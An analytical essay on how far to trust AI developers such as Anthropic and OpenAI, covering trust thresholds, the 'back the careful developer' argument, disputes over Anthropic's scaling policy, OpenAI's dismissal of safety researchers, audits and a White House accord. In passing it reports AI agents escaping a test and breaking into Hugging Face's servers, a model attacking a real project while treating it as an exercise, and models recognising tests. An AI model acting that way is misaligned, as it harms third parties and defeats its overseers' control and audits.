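The two approaches are compatible. A company that can stop a model has less to lose by relying on it, so it can reasonably give the model more work without being more confident in its intentions. A well-intentioned model loses little by being stoppable, much as an honest country loses little by admitting inspectors. Being able to stop a model helps less when harm happens fast, because the model can send a payment or publish a file before anyone notices. For tasks like these, the company should set its threshold for trusting the model by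 how much damage the model could do before somebody stopped it.

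## Whether to credit AI developers with good intentions

Most of what a manager knows about an AI model comes from the company that made it. The company runs most of the tests, writes the reports and decides when to release the model. Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded in September 2026 that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes the remark to point out that a long report can be incomplete. Anyone who relies on such reports has to decide how far to trust the company.

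It makes sense to talk of trusting a company, because a company makes promises and one can ask whether it will keep them when doing so becomes expensive. Some people think such talk is a mistake, since executives, staff, directors and investors all want different things. But a company's intentions, in this sense, are the aims that its decisions keep serving, whoever makes them. They can change faster than a person's, since a company can replace its leaders or take money from new investors.

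### What people need to trust a developer for

A translator who uses a chatbot for first drafts mainly needs it to work. If it gets worse, she can switch to another next month. Like Kant's merchant, the company has good reason to serve her well even if its leaders care only about money, so her satisfaction is weak evidence of their intentions. She would need more confidence in them before uploading a client's confidential contract.

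An engineer who joins the company takes a different kind of risk, because she can resign but cannot take back the improvements she has made to its models. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that his resignation letter drew more than 100 million views within days. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) describes his warning that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. Giving up such a job is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but weaker evidence about Anthropic's intentions, because his warning was about the whole AI race.

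A regulator who wrongly accepts a company's safety claims endangers people who have never dealt with the company. But she can usually demand evidence, so she seldom has to take the company's word.

Helping a developer gain power is the hardest of these decisions to reverse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a very powerful developer would do good worth 1 if it meant well and harm worth 50 if it did not. The trust threshold is then 50/51, or about 0.98. If the translator stands to gain or lose about the same amount by trying the chatbot, her threshold is only about 0.5. Someone with a credence of 0.8 that the company will behave well in both respects should use its chatbot but oppose giving it that much power.

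### The argument for backing the more careful developer

Many people who think AI is dangerous nevertheless work for a company that builds it, or support one. Their usual argument has four premises:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI, whether or not the careful developer does.
2. How dangerous it turns out to be depends on how carefully its builders work.
3. One developer is more careful than its rivals.
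4. Backing that developer does more good, by giving careful people more influence, than harm, by speeding up the race.

They conclude that backing the careful developer makes a catastrophe less likely.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) defends something close to the first premise, writing that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. In November, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* how one careful company might improve the others, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

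Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20 per cent if Developer A leads the field and 30 per cent if Developer B does, and A has a 40 per cent chance of leading. The overall risk is 26 per cent. If backing A raises its chance of leading to 50 per cent, the risk falls to 25 per cent.

This calculation does not require A to have good intentions. A company that ran a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe for profit would be behaving appallingly, and the argument would still favour it because B is worse. Someone can therefore accept the argument, take a job at A and go on thinking badly of its leaders. People who accept that A is better than B and then come to believe whatever A tells them have drawn a conclusion that the argument does not support.

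### Objections to the argument

The premise that somebody will build powerful AI anyway may be true partly because people believe it. If five companies each carry on only because the other four would, each is right about the others, but all five might stop if they could make a binding agreement. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great and he believes AI can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But he now wants companies and governments to slow down together, so he accepts that they have some choice about the pace. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a new campaign, Team Human, for an international agreement to slow AI down. People who think the race is inevitable have little reason to join the campaign, and the race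 becomes harder to stop without them.

Backing A may also speed up the race. If the extra competition raises the risk from each developer by two percentage points, to 22 and 32 per cent, the overall risk is 27 per cent even with A's improved chances, which is higher than before. Amodei acknowledges that a leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, but that being ahead also accelerates the field. He replies that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. Outsiders can check some of those sacrifices, but not how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic.

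How much a developer's care matters depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If the problem is so hard that the risk is 90 per cent with developer A in the lead and 92 per cent with developer B, raising A's chance of leading by ten points lowers the overall risk by only 0.2 points, and even a slight acceleration of AI development would cancel that reduction.

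Another weakness is that the argument sets no minimum standard for A. If B becomes more reckless, A can become more reckless too and still be the developer to back. Something like this has happened in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary rules for handling dangerous models that it has published since 2023. Help Net Security's *Does Anthropic deserve the trust of the cybersecurity community?*, an opinion piece, reports that Anthropic promised in earlier versions to keep the risk from its models below an acceptable level whatever competitors did. In the February 2026 version, Anthropic no longer promises to pause if its competitors don't. It argues that pausing alone would leave the least responsible developer in front. That is a serious reason, but the change makes the promise much less useful to anyone who wanted to know how much risk Anthropic would accept.

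The comparison also covers only the two developers. The engineer might do more good by working for a regulator or an outside auditor, or by supporting a law that binds both companies. If she already works at A, she should be wary of her judgement that A is the careful one, since people who depend on a company tend to think well of it. She could ask how she would judge the same record if it were B's.

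### The dispute over Anthropic's record

In November 2025 a critic published a long post arguing that Anthropic was untrustworthy and would remain so unless its governance changed. Some of the post relies on unnamed sources, but readers can compare several of the main charges with what Anthropic has published.

One charge is that Anthropic broke a promise not to push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. The critic reports that early investors came away from conversations with Amodei believing he had made such a commitment. Anthropic's public position was vaguer. In March 2023 it said that it had held back its first model, Claude, to use it for safety research, and that it aimed to be thoughtful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. A year later it announced a model that it said outperformed its peers on most common tests. The documents show a change of practice, but no public promise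 to stay behind the frontier. The evidence on whether Amodei made one in private is what people remember of the conversations.

The charge about the scaling policy is better documented. In October 2023 Anthropic promised to define its tests for each level of dangerous capability before training models at the level below. The October 2024 version omitted this promise, and in a later version's list of changes Anthropic acknowledged that it had decided not to keep it. According to the critic, Anthropic did not mention the change in its announcements, and it also dropped a promise to plan its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both changes. But readers who relied on the original policy could easily have missed them, and if a company can drop a promise without telling anyone, they should treat the promise mainly as a statement of its current plans.

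The critic also accuses Anthropic of working to weaken AI laws while claiming to favour regulation. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to write and follow safety plans. Anthropic later endorsed a successor, SB 53, praising its disclosure requirements and criticising SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates". The endorsement fits both the critic's view that the company prefers weak rules and the company's view that SB 1047 was badly designed. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 go well beyond disclosure, to testing, auditing and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, so the charge is less convincing now than when the critic made it.

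Anthropic often points to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the company's directors, as a safeguard against putting profit first. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the website AI Lab Watch, objects that stockholders can apparently overrule or even abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic has not published the details. A defender of the company replies that the Trust appoints a majority of the board and that Anthropic consults it on changes to the scaling policy. Both could be true, since the Trust might have real influence in ordinary times but lose it in a serious conflict with investors, when it would matter most.

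More broadly, defenders argued that leaders in a fast-moving field have to change their minds, so a gap between what they said in 2023 and what they do now need not show that they were insincere. They also argued that "untrustworthy" means little without a standard of comparison, such as other AI developers, companies in general, or people in general.

The critic answers the reply about changing minds by arguing that Anthropic's changes all go one way, towards fewer constraints on Anthropic. If its leaders were honestly learning, some of the changes should be inconvenient for the company. If there were five independent changes, each as likely to be convenient as inconvenient, the chance that all five would be convenient would be 1 in 32. But the changes may not be independent, because they may have a common cause, such as fiercer competition. A critic who collects evidence for a charge will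 also tend to leave out changes that don't fit it. Amodei's call to slow down, for example, went the other way, though a cynic could reply that a slowdown that binds every company would do Anthropic little harm.

One AI safety researcher suggested in the discussion that whether to trust Anthropic matters mostly when people are deciding whether to make it more powerful, for example by working to improve its models. He thought that many of its staff trust its leaders too much. The leaders also seemed to him much less worried than he is that AI systems will turn out to have bad goals, and therefore more likely to go ahead despite ambiguous warning signs. Even a sincere leader could thus make the same mistake as the executives in *AI 2027*. A credence near 1 in a developer's good intentions would therefore not justify giving it power, because the threshold applies to its conduct.

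### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

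The three give a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had asked METR to investigate an incident in which a swarm of its agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety before its short-term interests. In their joint letter, they add that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

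In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Forlini (2026) reports Wang's claim that OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. Wang says the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that the IT department failed to remove it when she no longer needed it and asked them to. The letter also denies that the three leaked concerns about monitoring OpenAI's latest model to a news site. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but it has not disclosed what they were. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

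Outsiders can learn little about motives from these statements. A company that had caught its staff mishandling secrets might keep the details private to protect the secrets or to avoid a lawsuit. A company that wanted to silence its staff would have even more reason to be vague. Researchers would deny wrongdoing if they were innocent, and probably also if they had broken a rule they thought unimportant. A manager may also have mixed motives, punishing a real breach more harshly because she finds the employee troublesome.

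Later events could be more informative. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or limiting what auditors can see. If OpenAI did so, their account would become more likely. Keeping METR on would count only slightly in OpenAI's favour, because a company under public scrutiny has reason to keep its auditors whatever its motives were in October.

In the meantime, fairness requires outsiders not to treat the three as guilty of misconduct, or the managers who dismissed them as guilty of retaliation. People can still make decisions without knowing which account is right. A legislator has reason in either case to protect employees who speak to safety auditors, because staff who fear for their jobs will tell auditors less. An engineer considering a job at OpenAI should also allow for the chance of losing it in a dispute that no outsider can judge.

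Evidence about a developer's intentions can be distorted when former employees aren't free to speak. In 2024, after an outsider revealed the restriction, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had barred former employees from criticising it, and said it would not enforce those terms. Until then, anyone who took the lack of complaints from former staff as a sign of good intentions would have given it too much weight.

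### Law, audits and costly commitments

A traveller does not need to know whether an airline's directors care about her, because the law requires the airline to maintain its aircraft and inspectors check that it does. AI developers in the United States have accepted a voluntary arrangement that is meant to work similarly. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*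 (Stan, 2026).

The Axios reporter Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks damage to its reputation, but not a fine or the loss of a licence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding. Legal force would also matter because, if every developer had to run the same tests, a careful one would no longer lose ground by running them, and it could no longer excuse a lapse by pointing to its rivals.

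How much an audit should reassure people depends on how likely it is to catch a developer that violates its safety policy. Suppose the public has a credence of 0.7 that a developer follows its policy, and compliant developers always pass. If the auditor would catch four violators in five, a clean report should raise that credence to about 0.92. If the developer has chosen an auditor who would catch only one in five, a clean report should raise it to only about 0.74. Readers of the report need to know who chose the auditor, who paid, and what the auditor was allowed to see.

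Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, with much the same access as employees, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and by November the evaluators had started work. They could notice what a company leaves out of its reports, which an auditor who reads only the finished documents would probably miss.

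Even a very good auditor can establish only some of what the public wants to know. She can check that a company ran the tests it promised and reported the results. She cannot certify that a model is safe if nobody knows how to test its safety, for example because the model recognises that it is being tested. She also cannot find out what the directors would do if they were too powerful for any auditor to hold to account. A company's good conduct under audit is weak evidence of what it would do unaudited.

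A commitment that requires sacrifice is better evidence of motives, provided that a badly intentioned company would not have made it. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to supply its models to the Pentagon unless the Pentagon agreed not to use them for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Help Net Security reports that the Pentagon dropped the company and labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation it normally reserves for foreign adversaries. The public rallied round Anthropic, so the refusal may have hurt the company less than it seemed to, but few companies would have risked that penalty for the publicity. The refusal is evidence that Anthropic will give up money to limit how the military uses its models. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would stop training a dangerous model, and two days earlier the company had loosened its policy on doing so.

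A pause in training would be more relevant to judging a developer's intentions. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei disclosed one in November. Its value as evidence depends on whether Anthropic could have trained sooner, since a company short of chips or facing technical trouble might also describe a delay as caution. An evaluator embedded at the company could find out the reason for the delay.

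### A crisis of trust

In August 2026 Amodei denied that his warnings had turned the public against AI. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, quotes his explanation that ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the technology industry, and suspect all three of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". He thought an advertisement promising that AI would cure cancer would only strike people as deceptive, but that "actually curing cancer" would work. In his view, the fairest criticism of AI companies is that they have not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

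A cure for cancer would show that AI companies can do what they say, and it would be a good reason to want more of their work. It would be weaker evidence of their intentions, because a company that cared only about profit would also want to cure cancer. Many people seem to be suspicious about who will control the technology and who will gain from it. Enforceable limits on the companies' power might address that suspicion, which better medicine would not. Amodei supports such limits and says the right rules could restrain the leading AI companies, including his own.

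Amodei's warnings are hard to interpret for the same reason. Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*, reports that Moreno, a United States senator, accused him of an "alarmist approach" ahead of Anthropic's planned sale of shares to the public. A sincere executive would warn people about dangers he believed in, but a calculating one might give the same warnings to make his product seem powerful or to invite rules that burden smaller rivals. Readers can still use other evidence, such as the Hugging Face incident, to assess whether the dangers are real without deciding whether Amodei is sincere.

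### Whether an AI system has reason to trust its developer

An AI model may also face the question of whether to trust its developer's intentions. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says that it cares about being honest with Claude, but has to balance this against other needs, such as testing Claude in artificial situations that would be too dangerous to create for real. It hopes to find ways to help Claude trust it when it counts. It also explains the reasons for its instructions and commits to preserving the weights (the numbers that define a model) of the models it has deployed, except in extreme cases. These are some grounds for trust, if Claude is the kind of thing that can trust. But a model is in a poor position to assess them, because it learned most of what it knows about its developer through training that the developer controlled. The same training could have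 made it trusting whether or not the developer deserved it, so its trust gives other people only weak evidence of the developer's good intentions. Developers still have a practical reason to be believable. Mythos 5 attacked a real project while describing its targets as characters in an exercise, and a model that often meets invented situations has some reason to doubt that a situation is real. If a developer had a way of telling its models the truth and never used it in tests, the models would have better reason to believe the developer in an emergency.
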